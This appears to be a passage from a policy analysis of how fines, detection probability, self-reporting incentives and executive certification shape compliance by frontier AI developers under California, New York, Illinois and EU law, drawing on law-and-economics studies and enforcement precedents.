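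The basic model assumes that offenders are risk neutral and know their chances of being caught, that an examination always reveals the truth, and that F can be as large as the offender's entire wealth. Kaplow and Shavell relax some of these assumptions and find that self-reporting still helps. For example, if examinations miss some breaches, r has to be lower, but the savings from confessions are larger.

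The model's most important assumption for AI is that the authority keeps examining companies that don't report violations. If it doesn't, the probability of detection, p, is zero, and a developer has no reason to confess if confessing carries any penalty. Self-reporting can therefore supplement a regulator's other sources of evidence but cannot replace them. The model also assumes that the official penalty for reporting, r, is all a developer loses by coming forward. If a developer also fears that its report will lead to lawsuits from victims and investors, that penalty must be even lower to induce it to report.

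Kaplow and Shavell give three likely reasons why offenders do not report themselves in practice. The discount for reporting is often too small. Some offenders underestimate the risk of detection or do not know they have broken a rule, which could easily happen when a company and its critics read the same safety framework differently. Others know that their own breach is unusually hard to find. A developer that has skipped tests on a model it uses only in-house may estimate its chance of detection at 2% rather than 10%. It would then report only if the penalty for reporting were $12 million or less, so a reduced penalty of $60 million would not lead developers to report the breaches that outsiders are least able to discover.

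They also argue that the discount for confessing should shrink as evidence builds up. When an authority knows of a break-in but not who was behind it, as happened at Hugging Face, an early confession saves it the entire search and deserves a large reduction in the penalty. A company that waits until the records already point to it has much less to offer.

### Why the fine cannot simply grow

In theory, a state that cannot inspect could compensate with larger fines. Raising the probability of detection takes investigators and courts, whereas raising the fine takes only a change in the law. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of a $4,000 fine with a 25% chance of detection and a $10,000 fine with a 10% chance. Both cost an offender $1,000 on average, but the second needs much less policing. Becker found that if offenders are risk-neutral, this reasoning leads to almost no detection and enormous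 penalties.

One obstacle is that a company cannot lose more than it has. To deter the $50 million breach, F has to be $5 billion when p is 1%, and $50 billion when p is 0.1%. For a developer worth $2 billion, no fine is large enough once p falls below 2.5%. Setting a higher fine in the statute would not deter it more, because its owners would already lose the whole company. Legislators can partly solve this problem by requiring a bond or insurance in advance.

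Courts may also reject very large fines. The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the EU AI Act requires fines to be proportionate. A $5 billion fine for skipping a test would be difficult to defend under either if nobody was harmed. Becker also recognised that judges and juries may refuse to convict when they think the punishment is too harsh, so p can fall as F rises. If doubling the fine from $600 million to $1.2 billion cut p from 10% to 4%, the expected penalty would fall from $60 million to $48 million, and the larger fine would no longer deter the breach.

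Very large fines also remove an offender's reason to avoid a worse offence. Stigler's example is a thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 and so might as well steal $5,000. He used the term "marginal deterrence" for the incentive to choose the smaller offence, which comes from penalizing the larger one more.

Suppose the fine is $600 million whether a company only skips safety tests or also destroys the records. If destroying the records lowers the probability of detection from 10% to 5%, it cuts the expected penalty from $60 million to $30 million. The fine for doing both must be at least $1.2 billion to remove that advantage. If fines cannot exceed $600 million, legislators could instead cut the fine for only skipping the tests to $300 million. But the expected penalty would then be only $30 million, so the company would skip the tests. Polinsky and Shavell describe this conflict in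 general terms: keeping penalties for less serious violations low enough to leave room for heavier ones can mean too little deterrence of the less serious violations.

A daily fine avoids the problem for a continuing breach, since each further day adds to the total. It stops working if the total reaches a cap, or if the company expects to go bankrupt anyway.

### When the harm could exceed any company's worth

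The penalties discussed so far are meant to take away the developer's gain. Economists often set fines to make the offender pay for the harm instead. The fine then equals the harm divided by the detection probability, so a $1,000 harm that authorities punish a quarter of the time calls for a $4,000 fine. A company facing this fine will break the rule only if it gains more than others lose.

Punishing a developer only after a disaster works badly when the harm could exceed what the developer is worth. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion is considering a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $1 billion, but the developer can lose at most $100 billion, so its expected penalty is only $100 million. It would go ahead for any gain above $100 million, even one far smaller than the expected harm.

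Polinsky and Shavell's solution is to punish the dangerous act without waiting for the harm. In their example, one in ten substandard chemical tanks will burst. Fining a company $1 million for using such a tank deters as well as fining it $10 million when the tank bursts, and the company is more likely to be able to pay the smaller fine. In the AI example, the fine for the release itself would be $1 billion if detection were certain, or $10 billion if the probability of detection were 10%, and the developer could pay either. This is a good reason to penalize breaches of safety duties even when they have hurt nobody.

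Setting the fine is difficult because someone has to estimate the probability of a disaster. Engineers can estimate how often tanks burst because many have, but no comparable record exists for disasters caused by AI, and experts may disagree by a factor of a hundred. If the chance of the $1 trillion disaster were one in 100,000 rather than one in 1,000, the fine at 10% detection would fall from $10 billion to $100 million.

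Polinsky and Shavell also argue that the state should usually let some harmful acts go undeterred, because catching the last few offenders costs more than it saves. This is sensible for littering, but much less so when one undeterred act could kill thousands of people and the developer would have no money left to compensate the victims. In those cases, the state needs a way to stop the act beforehand as well as a penalty for committing it.

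### Evidence from paper mills

There is good evidence from American paper mills that fines reduce violations, both at the companies fined and at others. *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance* (Shimshack and Ward, 2005) followed 217 large pulp and paper mills under 23 state and federal authorities from 1988 to 1996. The mills had to report their discharges of two common water pollutants every month, so the researchers could see violations whether or not an authority punished them. In an average month, slightly more than 2% of the mills violated a limit, and just under half did so at least once in the nine years.

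One additional fine reduced the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. Other mills responded almost as strongly as the fined mill. Formal warnings and orders that carried no fine had no detectable effect, and an extra inspection reduced violations much less than an extra fine did.

Shimshack and Ward attribute the result to the regulator's reputation. Authorities punished few of the violations they knew about, so a fine gave mills new information, and every mill in the state raised its estimate of the risk. In the basic rule, the fine raised companies' estimate of p, even though the law had not changed.

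A fine on one frontier developer could similarly deter the others, since there are so few that every company's lawyers would hear of the first large fine within hours. But the mills' regulators already had the evidence. They received a pollution figure from each mill every month, inspected each mill about 1.1 times a year on average, and could seek prison sentences for employees who falsified reports. Shimshack and Ward checked whether reported pollution changed when an inspector was present and found no significant sign that it did. Other mills therefore learned from a fine mainly that the regulator was willing to punish. AI developers also have reason to doubt that regulators can find a breach. If a state fined one company after a victim exposed its breach, rivals would learn little about their own chances of hiding a breach that has no victim.

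The mills also faced the same choice every month, whereas a developer may release only a few major models a year. Stigler observed that the chance of at least one conviction rises with the number of offences, which gives criminals a reason to attempt rare but very large ones. If each breach has a 10% chance of being punished, a company that commits ten breaches has a 65% chance of being punished at least once, compared with 10% for a company that commits a single, very profitable breach. The two-thirds figure is therefore more useful as evidence that companies learn from one another's fines than as a forecast of how AI developers would respond.

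### Pollution on days when nobody measures

Offenders can choose when and where to break a rule, which a single value of p does not capture. The US Environmental Protection Agency lets many air-quality stations measure particle pollution only one day in six and publishes the dates in advance. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used satellite readings from 2001 to 2013 to examine pollution on the other five days.

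Particle pollution around these stations was 1.6% lower on the days they measured it. The gap exceeded 7% when a county's recent pollution had come close to the legal limit, and almost vanished when the air had recently been good. Zou found no gap around stations that measured every day, and the gap disappeared after a station closed, so it is unlikely to be a coincidence. On measuring days, cities were also 10% more likely to issue public warnings asking people to pollute less. Local governments may therefore have contributed to the gap, since they too faced costs if their county broke the limit.

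Some officials may also have switched off pollution monitors. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) found that the sampling rate of a Jersey City monitor already under suspicion fell by 33% on days when the authorities had issued a pollution alert. Zou told the podcast Resources Radio that the federal Acid Rain Program discourages such gaps by filling in missing readings with recent maximum values. A power plant that stops measuring therefore looks dirtier than it probably is.

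The parallel in AI is an audit or evaluation on a known date. The average gap in Zou's study was small, about the same as the difference in air quality between weekdays and weekends, but a developer can change its practices faster than a city can clean its air. It can tighten access to its model weights or switch on extra monitoring in an afternoon, and relax both once the auditors have left. It has more trouble hiding that it skipped a test due months earlier, provided it must keep records that staff cannot alter.

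Average detection rates can therefore mislead. Suppose p is 19% for breaches involving released models and 1% for those involving models a company uses only in-house. The average is 10%, and at that rate a $600 million fine seems large enough to deter the $50 million breach. But a developer that can make the same gain with an in-house model will do so, because the expected fine there is only $6 million. An authority that can raise only one of the two rates should usually raise the lower one.

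### More detection or larger fines

The basic rule treats doubling p and doubling F as equally good. Many people with experience in the courts believe that the certainty of punishment matters more than its severity. Becker cited two studies from the 1960s, on seven serious crimes across American states, that mostly supported them. In his theory, a stronger response to certainty than to severity would mean that the offenders liked taking risks.

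Evidence about robbery and car theft may not apply to decisions by a company's board, and there is less evidence on companies. According to *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental compliance, earlier findings conflicted and nobody had formally compared how the likelihood and severity of punishment affect regulated companies. There is no record to study yet for frontier developers, since no fine under the new state laws is known. Each company has to guess how likely it is to be caught, and optimistic companies will underestimate the risk.

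Whether to raise fines or improve detection first depends on the law. Under a $1 million cap, the $50 million breach would be profitable even with perfect detection, so legislators have to raise the fine before better evidence can help. Where a fine can reach 3% of a large company's turnover, it is already big enough to deter a breach of that size if p is above about 8%, so extra money should go into finding breaches.

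## Fines

The way the law calculates a fine determines whether it can outweigh the gain from a breach. Legislators have tried four methods for AI developers: a cap on each violation, a share of worldwide turnover, a daily sum, and a share of the model's training cost.

| Method | Law or bill | Fine | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cap per violation | California SB 53 | Up to $1 million | In force |
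| Cap per violation | New York RAISE Act; Illinois SB 315 | Up to $1 million for the first, $3 million for each later one | Both apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Share of turnover | EU AI Act, Article 101 | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Sum per day | New York RAISE Act 2.0 | Up to $1 million a day, or $3 million a day for later violations | Bill |
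| Sum per day | Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | At least $1 million a day | Bill |
| Share of training cost | California SB 1047, draft of June 2024 | Up to 10% of computing cost, or 30% for later violations | Vetoed in September 2024 |

### What each method does to the incentive

Under SB 53's penalty clause, which appears in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a large developer can be fined if it fails to publish or send a required document, makes a false statement about its risks or its compliance, fails to report an incident, or fails to follow its own framework. New York's list of violations is almost identical. Illinois adds failing to obtain the yearly audit, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*.

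A fixed cap is easy to apply because the state doesn't need to know the company's finances. But it matters less as the company grows. A developer with $20 billion in yearly turnover takes in $1 million about every 26 minutes. New York's legislature originally passed caps of $10 million and $30 million, then cut them to $1 million and $3 million in the final deal, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Governor Hochul reportedly wanted a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), the sponsors still presented the $3 million cap as an improvement on California's law.

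The €15 million figure sets the maximum fine only for providers with less than €500 million in turnover. Above that, the maximum is a share of turnover, so it rises with a company's ability to pay, which may have little to do with what the company gained from the breach. A conglomerate that earns most of its money from advertising faces a much higher maximum than a specialist laboratory that commits the same breach with a similar model. Article 101 refers to the provider's turnover, so a small subsidiary might argue that its parent's sales do not count.

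A daily fine gives a company that is already in breach a reason to stop. The RAISE Act 2.0 bill would impose daily fines and extend the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years, according to PYMNTS. A federal bill introduced by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal in September 2025 would require developers to put their most advanced systems through a government testing programme before deployment. The minimum fine under that bill would be $1 million a day.

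Daily fines suit breaches with a clear end, such as a missing report. It is harder to say when a false statement stops being a breach, because the breach could end when the company corrects the statement or when customers stop relying on it.

The California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024) used the training-cost method. The bill valued computing power at average cloud prices at the time of training and covered only models whose computing power cost more than $100 million. The maximum fine for a first violation would therefore always have exceeded $10 million, even for a start-up with no revenue.

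A developer that found a cheaper way to train an equally dangerous model would have faced a smaller fine. Using market prices meant the state would not have needed the company's actual bills, but it would still have had to find out how much computing the developer used. The draft did address one way to avoid paying by letting courts hold affiliated companies jointly liable if they had arranged their structure to limit liability unreasonably.

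### From complaint to appeal

In California, the Attorney General must sue to obtain a fine under SB 53. Watchdogs and employees can provide evidence but cannot sue for the fine themselves. In New York, the Attorney General may first hear of an incident from the new office in the Department of Financial Services. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires that office to consider passing on the incident reports it receives, but lets it decide whether to do so.

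In Europe, the Commission investigates, decides the case and sets the fine itself. It can act on its own initiative, on an anonymous tip from an insider, or on a complaint from a "downstream provider", a company that builds its product on somebody else's model. Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) notes that the Commission's general complaints tool does not cover the duties of model providers. A member of the public who spots a missing safety document therefore has no formal complaint channel, but can still write to the Commission.

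SB 53's penalty clause does not mention intent. The Attorney General has to prove that the failure occurred, presumably to the usual civil standard of more likely than not. The warning sign in the earlier example, which leaves a 30% chance of a breach, falls well short of that standard, but two independent signs that raise the chance to 77% might be enough. A company accused of making a false statement, however, can defend itself by showing that it spoke reasonably and in good faith.

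CMS's *Codes of conduct, confidentiality and penalties, delegation of power and committee procedure* (2024) summarises Article 101 as allowing the Commission to fine a model provider only for an intentional or negligent breach. Negligence should be easy to show when a company misses a deadline it knew about, but harder when the company and the regulator interpret an ambiguous rule differently.

Once the state has proved a breach, the court must set a fine below the cap. SB 53 and the RAISE Act require it to consider the severity of the violation but do not define severity. Article 101 requires the Commission to consider the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and any commitments the company made under the Code of Practice. None of these provisions sets a fixed discount for companies that report themselves, so a developer deciding whether to report a breach cannot calculate how much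 doing so would reduce its fine.

A developer that loses in California can appeal to a higher state court. In the EU, the Commission must show the company its preliminary findings and hear the company's reply before it imposes a fine. The company can then challenge the fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

### One breach that lasts 30 days

Suppose a developer releases a model without a safeguard that its framework requires and adds the safeguard 30 days later. The developer has a turnover of $20 billion, the model's computing power cost $500 million, and this is the developer's first breach. The table gives the maximum fine under each law that caps fines, assuming the law covers the breach.

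| Law | Counted as one violation | Counted as one violation per day |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | $1 million | $30 million |
| RAISE Act and SB 315 | $1 million | $88 million |
| RAISE Act with its original caps | $10 million | $880 million |
| SB 1047, June 2024 draft | $50 million | $4.4 billion |

The maximum fine for a 30-day breach would be $1 million if the breach is counted once and $88 million if it is counted daily ($1 million for the first day and $3 million for each of the other 29). New York's negotiators cut the cap from $10 million to $1 million, but today's cap counted daily would permit a much larger fine than the original cap counted once.

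Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act specifies whether each day of a breach is a separate violation. An Attorney General could argue that it is, because a developer has to comply with its framework every day. The RAISE Act also lets the state office penalise a developer that operates without a disclosure statement, and AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026* gives that penalty as $1,000 a day. If that figure is right, a developer in New York has a good argument that the legislators deliberately left out daily fines for the main breaches.

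Illinois developers could make the same argument because SB 315 allows daily penalties for missed disclosure deadlines, according to MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*. The question is less settled in California because SB 53's penalty clause has no daily fine for comparison.

RAISE Act 2.0 would settle how violations are counted in New York. The same breach could bring a fine of up to $30 million as a first violation and $90 million as a repeat. Counting matters less under the EU's rule, because the maximum fine for this company is $600 million and the length of the breach affects only how close the fine comes to that maximum.

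A court could also count violations by something other than days. The Midas Project claims that three of OpenAI's safety reports each omitted ratings for four dangers. If that is a breach, a court could count one violation, three (one per report) or twelve (one per missing rating), and the maximum fine under SB 53 would be $1 million, $3 million or $12 million.

California's Unfair Competition Law, which the state used to sue OpenAI in November, caps penalties at $2,500 per violation, but the total can be large when a court counts many violations. In *People v. Johnson & Johnson* (2022), a case about the marketing of pelvic mesh implants, a California appeal court upheld about $302 million in penalties. The trial court had set $1,250 per violation, and the appeal court upheld roughly 240,000 violations, most of them copies of misleading marketing material. If a court treated each of about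 80 losses of control at OpenAI as one violation, the maximum penalty would be $200,000. If it found that OpenAI had sent a misleading safety claim to 100,000 customers and counted each customer as one violation, the maximum would be $250 million, so this older law could lead to larger penalties than a newer one with a higher cap.

### Fines that need only public evidence

Failure to publish a required document is the easiest breach to punish. If a large developer releases a new model without a transparency report, or publishes a framework that skips a required topic, the Attorney General can prove the breach with a copy of the website. New York and Illinois will be able to see from their own files who has not registered. New York has opened its registration portal, but a spokesperson declined to explain how the state would act against companies that ignore it, according to The Paypers' *New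 York RAISE Act*.

Proving that an incident report was late is slightly harder, because the state knows when the report arrived but may not know when the reporting period began. New York's 72-hour period starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough to reasonably believe so. If newspapers linked a death to a model on 1 March and the report arrived on 1 April, public evidence would probably be enough to show that it was late. But if the developer replied that it had needed four weeks to confirm its model was involved, the state would need internal messages to show otherwise.

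Public evidence is nearly useless for proving that a company did a risk assessment badly in private. Suppose a company promises in its framework to test whether a new model could help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. Its testers ask the model ten easy questions, and it publishes a summary saying it found no serious risk. A thorough study could have produced the same summary. The Attorney General would need the test records to prove a breach, and might lose even with them, because the framework didn't specify how hard the questions had to be.

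Fines that rely on internal records can also discourage companies from keeping good ones. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that careful monitoring produces evidence against the company that does it, while a company that monitors little can plausibly claim ignorance. They write mainly about businesses that use AI agents, but developers have the same incentive, because a laboratory that logs every warning from its agents creates more evidence for a prosecutor to use.

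### The enforcement record

As of early December 2026, no frontier developer is known to have been fined under any of the laws in the first table. The New York and Illinois acts do not yet apply. SB 53 has been in force for eleven months, but California is not known to have sued anyone under it.

The closest thing to a penalty case is California's pending lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. The state is seeking civil penalties under older laws.

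The European Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, while Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. One set went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the Office, both of which the Office could see without an inspection. The other set asked about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring models after release. The Commission has not named the recipients, though Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models.

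These requests come before formal proceedings and do not accuse anyone of a breach. The Commission opened a formal investigation of X in January 2026 over sexualised images made with its Grok tool, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). That investigation is under the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, so it does not test the safety duties on model developers.

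The absence of fines in Europe after four months is not surprising. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission official promised a "constructive dialogue" with providers. Large fines on American companies also provoke political backlash. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine on Google under a competition law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of retaliation. Researchers and civil-society groups have urged the Commission to use its powers anyway. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the organisations behind that appeal, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to shape enforcement for years.

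### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can make a breach more common. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini (2000) found this in *A Fine Is a Price*, a 20-week study of ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel. When parents collected their children late, a teacher had to stay behind with them. For the first four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres then introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, per child when parents came more than ten minutes late. The monthly fee was about 1,400 shekels. The other four centres never charged a fine.

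Late arrivals at the six centres roughly doubled over the next few weeks. There was no such rise at the four comparison centres. After the six centres dropped the fine in week 17, parents kept coming late at the higher rate.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations for why more parents came late after the fine was introduced. Parents may not have known how a centre would react if they kept coming late, and learned from the fine that the consequences were mild. Or they may have felt bad about imposing on a teacher until the fine made her extra time a service they could buy.

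The first explanation applies quite well to AI developers. No company yet knows what California will do about a serious breach of SB 53. If the first case ends with a $1 million payment and no further consequences, every other developer will learn that the penalty for a breach is small. A fine deters other companies when it is harsher than they expected and encourages them when it is milder, which is compatible with the evidence from American paper mills.

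The second explanation is weaker for companies because they do not feel guilt, although their safety staff may lose an internal argument once the finance department can calculate what the breach would cost. The experiment is also limited as evidence about AI. It covered ten centres, where teachers saw every late parent, so detection was certain. It tested only one very small fine, so it does not show that a $600 million fine would encourage breaches.

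One remedy is to impose larger fines for repeat violations, as New York and Illinois do. But tripling a $1 million fine does little to deter a breach worth $50 million. The higher fine also applies only if the state discovers more than one breach. If each breach independently has a 10% chance of being detected, the chance of catching both of two breaches is 1%. Neither New York's text nor the summaries of the Illinois act make clear whether a "subsequent" violation has to follow a judgment on the first. If it does not, a state could seek the higher fine for several breaches in a single lawsuit, which would make the increase much more useful.

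Publicity may deter AI developers more than the fine itself. At the day-care centres, parents paid the fine with their monthly bill, so nobody else had to know. A lawsuit against an AI developer is public, and the company cannot easily predict how many customers or researchers it will lose. New York's annual safety report will add little publicity, because the law requires the office to anonymise and combine the incident information it publishes. A quiet settlement with no admission of wrongdoing would also remove most of the deterrent effect of publicity.

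A company is less able to treat a fine as a price for breaking the rules when the authority also orders it to stop, because paying does not let it continue. Edwin Weijdema, a technology officer at the data-backup company Veeam, expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year of EU enforcement. He told Help Net Security that having to stop using a system until it is proven compliant could hurt a company more than a one-off penalty. That is one vendor's forecast, but Article 101 combines the two, because a provider that ignores a corrective measure can be fined for that as well. SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

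### Reluctance to punish a single failure

Regulators often hesitate to impose a heavy fine for a first failure. Reed and colleagues, who studied data protection, financial services and online platforms in Britain, explain that these regimes mainly require companies to have good systems for managing risk. Even a good system only makes failures rarer, so one failure does not prove that the system was bad, and a severe penalty is hard to justify. Microsoft funded the research, but the argument does not depend on that.

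Britain's Information Commissioner's Office has a policy of using stronger powers as problems become more frequent or severe, taking self-reporting and cooperation into account. It reserves the right to use its strongest powers at once in serious cases.

Waiting for a pattern of breaches before imposing a fine is fair to companies that make honest mistakes, and it keeps them willing to talk to the regulator. It works badly when the regulator cannot inspect, because a failure may look isolated only because nobody found the others. Suppose a developer has committed ten breaches, each with an independent 10% chance of discovery. The chance that the regulator has found no more than one is 74%, so it would usually treat a habitual offender as a company that had breached its duties once or not at all.

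Waiting is also riskier when a single failure could be catastrophic. A data protection office can learn from hundreds of small leaks before a very bad one, but a frontier developer's second serious failure could kill people.

A regulator can give weight to the argument about isolated failures and still check for itself whether a failure was isolated. After finding one breach, it could ask for the test records of the developer's other recent models before deciding on the fine. The Commission can demand these documents directly if it needs them to assess compliance, whereas California's Attorney General would have to use a subpoena or a lawsuit.

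## Penalties for silence, false statements and missing proof

It is much easier to prove that a developer失 failed to submit a document than that it skipped a safety test. If a regulator asks for a report by Friday and has nothing by Monday, it can prove the breach from its own files. A state that cannot inspect a developer can therefore punish it for withholding information, without having to prove what the information would have revealed. The chance of detecting silence is close to 100%, so the penalty only has to exceed what the developer gains by keeping quiet.

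Lying is harder to punish than silence because someone has to discover the truth. Legislators have five ways to deal with both, but most do not yet apply to frontier developers.

| Device | Trigger | Status for frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for silence or falsehood | A refusal, a missing document or a false statement | Law in the EU and California; in New York and Illinois from January 2027 |
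| Presumption of breach, or a permission that lapses | No proof of safety by a deadline | Not law; New York requires only a current registration |
| Certification by a senior officer | A false certificate | Bill in New York |
| Loss of protection from lawsuits | A private certifier withdraws its approval | Proposal |
| Bond or compulsory insurance | An event defined in advance | Proposal; law in mining, oil and nuclear power |

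### Refusing to answer, or answering falsely

The EU has the strongest rules of this kind. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that runs a reference site on the AI Act, says the Commission can fine a provider for ignoring a request for information, supplying deficient information, or denying access to a model the Commission wants to evaluate. The Commission can prove a refusal by showing only its own request and the missed deadline. Providers must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will reach 10²⁵ operations. The Institute thinks the Commission could probably fine providers that fail to notify it.

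The maximum fine for refusing to answer the Commission is the same as for breaching a safety duty. A developer that expects the maximum fine for a hidden breach therefore loses little by refusing, unless the Commission can add the two fines together. EU competition law handles this better because it lets the Commission fine a company for each day it fails to reply.

The Commission has punished false answers before. In 2014, during its review of Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp, Facebook told it that the two services' accounts could not be reliably matched automatically. Two years later, WhatsApp announced that it might link users' phone numbers to their Facebook accounts. The Commission concluded that the matching had been possible in 2014 and that Facebook staff had known this, and it fined the company €110 million in 2017. The false answer came to light through a change to Facebook's own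 product, and one about an AI model that never leaves the laboratory could stay hidden for much longer.

SB 53 gives officials no special power to request information, so California can fine a developer only for omitting a document the act requires or for making a materially false or misleading statement. New York's rules are similar. Its Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November, according to The National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act: 2027 Requirements and Compliance Guide* (2026). The state office asks for summaries of internal-use assessments within 30 days of each quarter's end, so it will notice a late one at once.

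A vague statement such as "We take internal risks seriously" is hard to prove false because it could be true of almost any company. A single dated email could disprove a more specific statement, such as "We tested this model for cyber-offence on 3 March, before staff began using it". Regulators' reporting forms should therefore ask for dates, names of tests and the version of the model. Even then, the good-faith defence in both states could excuse a false answer.

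The text of the RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate does not list failing to keep unredacted documents for the required five years among the failures that the Attorney General can punish. Under federal law, by contrast, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal investigation can go to prison for up to 20 years, and anyone who knowingly lies to a federal agency about something material faces up to five years. A developer's agreement with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation is voluntary, so the developer may decline to tell the Center anything, but its staff may not lie to the Center.

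### Making the developer prove its case

Normally the state has to prove a breach. A law can reverse that burden by presuming that a developer is in breach unless it shows otherwise, but the state still has to bring a case. A law can also make permission to use a model expire on a fixed date unless the developer has filed proof of safety. If the developer hasn't filed, using the model after that date is a breach without any action by the state.

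Drug companies work under the second kind of rule, because they may not sell a new medicine until they show that it is safe and effective. The EU applies a similar rule, known as "no data, no market", to chemicals. Manufacturers must register safety data before selling a tonne or more of any substance in a year.

New York has a partial version of such a rule for AI. Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* bars large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement, renewed every two years. But the statement is only a registration form, so a developer can keep its permission without proving anything about safety. The penalty for operating without one is just $1,000 a day. Legislators could make the rule much stronger by adding proof of the required assessments to the form.

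The American AI Security Act, a bill that Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced in Congress on 10 November, comes closer to a test of safety. It would make developers give the National Security Agency access to covered models before releasing them. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports that the agency would have 30 days for its review and could get another 30. Developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before release, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline. That protects companies from endless delay, but an understaffed agency would approve models by default.

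If a missing record is presumed to mean a breach, some developers that complied will be treated as if they had not. Suppose 50 of 1,000 developers skipped a required test, and 45 of them cannot produce a record of it. If 5% of the 950 that ran the test cannot produce a record either, that adds about 48 developers. Slightly more than half of the developers without a record would then have run the test.

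Legislators can largely avoid this problem by making record-keeping a separate duty. A developer that tested its model but kept no record would then have broken a rule it could easily have followed, and the state would not have to guess whether the test took place. The penalty for a missing record should be smaller than the penalty for skipping the test, but not so small that a developer that skipped the test would rather claim to have lost the record.

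### Making a named person sign

A company that lies about its safety tests keeps the profit, but the person who signs the statement usually gets only a small part of it, so personal liability can deter the lie with a much smaller penalty. Suppose a company gains $50 million from an early release and the responsible executive gets a $500,000 bonus. If there is a 2% chance of detection, deterring the company takes a $2.5 billion penalty, while deterring the executive takes a penalty she considers as bad as losing $25 million. Few executives could pay that much, but many would regard prison or the end of their career as at least as bad.

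New York's RAISE Act 2.0 bill would require a senior officer to certify a developer's filings, according to PYMNTS, which mentions no personal penalty for a false certificate. It is already a crime in New York to knowingly file a false written statement with a public office, so prosecutors might not need a new offence. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) reports that the bill would newly require developers to disclose every quarter how much of their AI research is automated, and to report a significant increase in a model's risk within 72 hours. State-licensed examiners would also evaluate the company's safety practices, so the officer would know that an outsider might check the filings she certified.

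The best-known model is the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed in 2002 after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed American company to certify that, to their knowledge, each quarterly and annual report contains no material falsehood, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An officer who knowingly certifies a false report can face a fine of $1 million and ten years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if they did so wilfully. Many executives protect themselves by asking the managers below them to sign too, which leaves a record of who vouched for what.

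Evidence of the act's effect is mixed. Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys (2008), in *Real and Accrual-Based Earnings Management in the Pre- and Post-Sarbanes-Oxley Periods*, studied two ways managers make profits look better. They can choose flattering accounting estimates, or they can change the business itself, for example by cutting research or offering discounts to bring sales forward. The use of flattering estimates increased until 2002 and fell after the act, while changes to the business became more common. Managers apparently moved to a method harder for auditors to challenge. The act changed auditing, boards and penalties at about the same time, so the study cannot isolate the effect of the signature.

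AI executives could make the same kind of switch. An officer who must certify that the company ran every test in its framework can make the certificate true by removing tests from the framework.

Proving what an executive knew is the main difficulty. Richard Scrushy, the head of the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for false certification under the act. All five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty to taking part in a fraud of about $2.7 billion, and several of them testified against him. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every charge.

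Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since 2016, avoids part of this difficulty. The regulator holds a written statement of each senior manager's responsibilities. If the firm breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulator can punish the manager for not taking the steps reasonably expected of someone in that position, without having to prove that the manager knew of the breach. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that a supplier was ready for a computer migration, which failed.

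A British law of 2013 would have made bank managers prove that they had taken reasonable steps, but the government dropped this requirement before it took effect, and the regulator now has to prove that they did not. Britain also has a crime of taking a reckless decision that causes a bank to fail, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison, but its conditions are so narrow that prosecutors will rarely be able to use it.

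British regulators have also punished a chief executive over a false statement. In 2025 a tribunal upheld a ban on Jes Staley, Barclays' former chief executive, for recklessly approving a letter to the Financial Conduct Authority that misdescribed his relationship with Jeffrey Epstein, and set his fine at about £1.1 million. Much of the evidence came from emails that JPMorgan, his previous employer, gave to the Authority. Executives who sign a statement face a greater penalty if they lie, but the Authority still needed another source to expose the false statement. For AI, that source would often be a whistleblower.

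### Taking away a legal benefit

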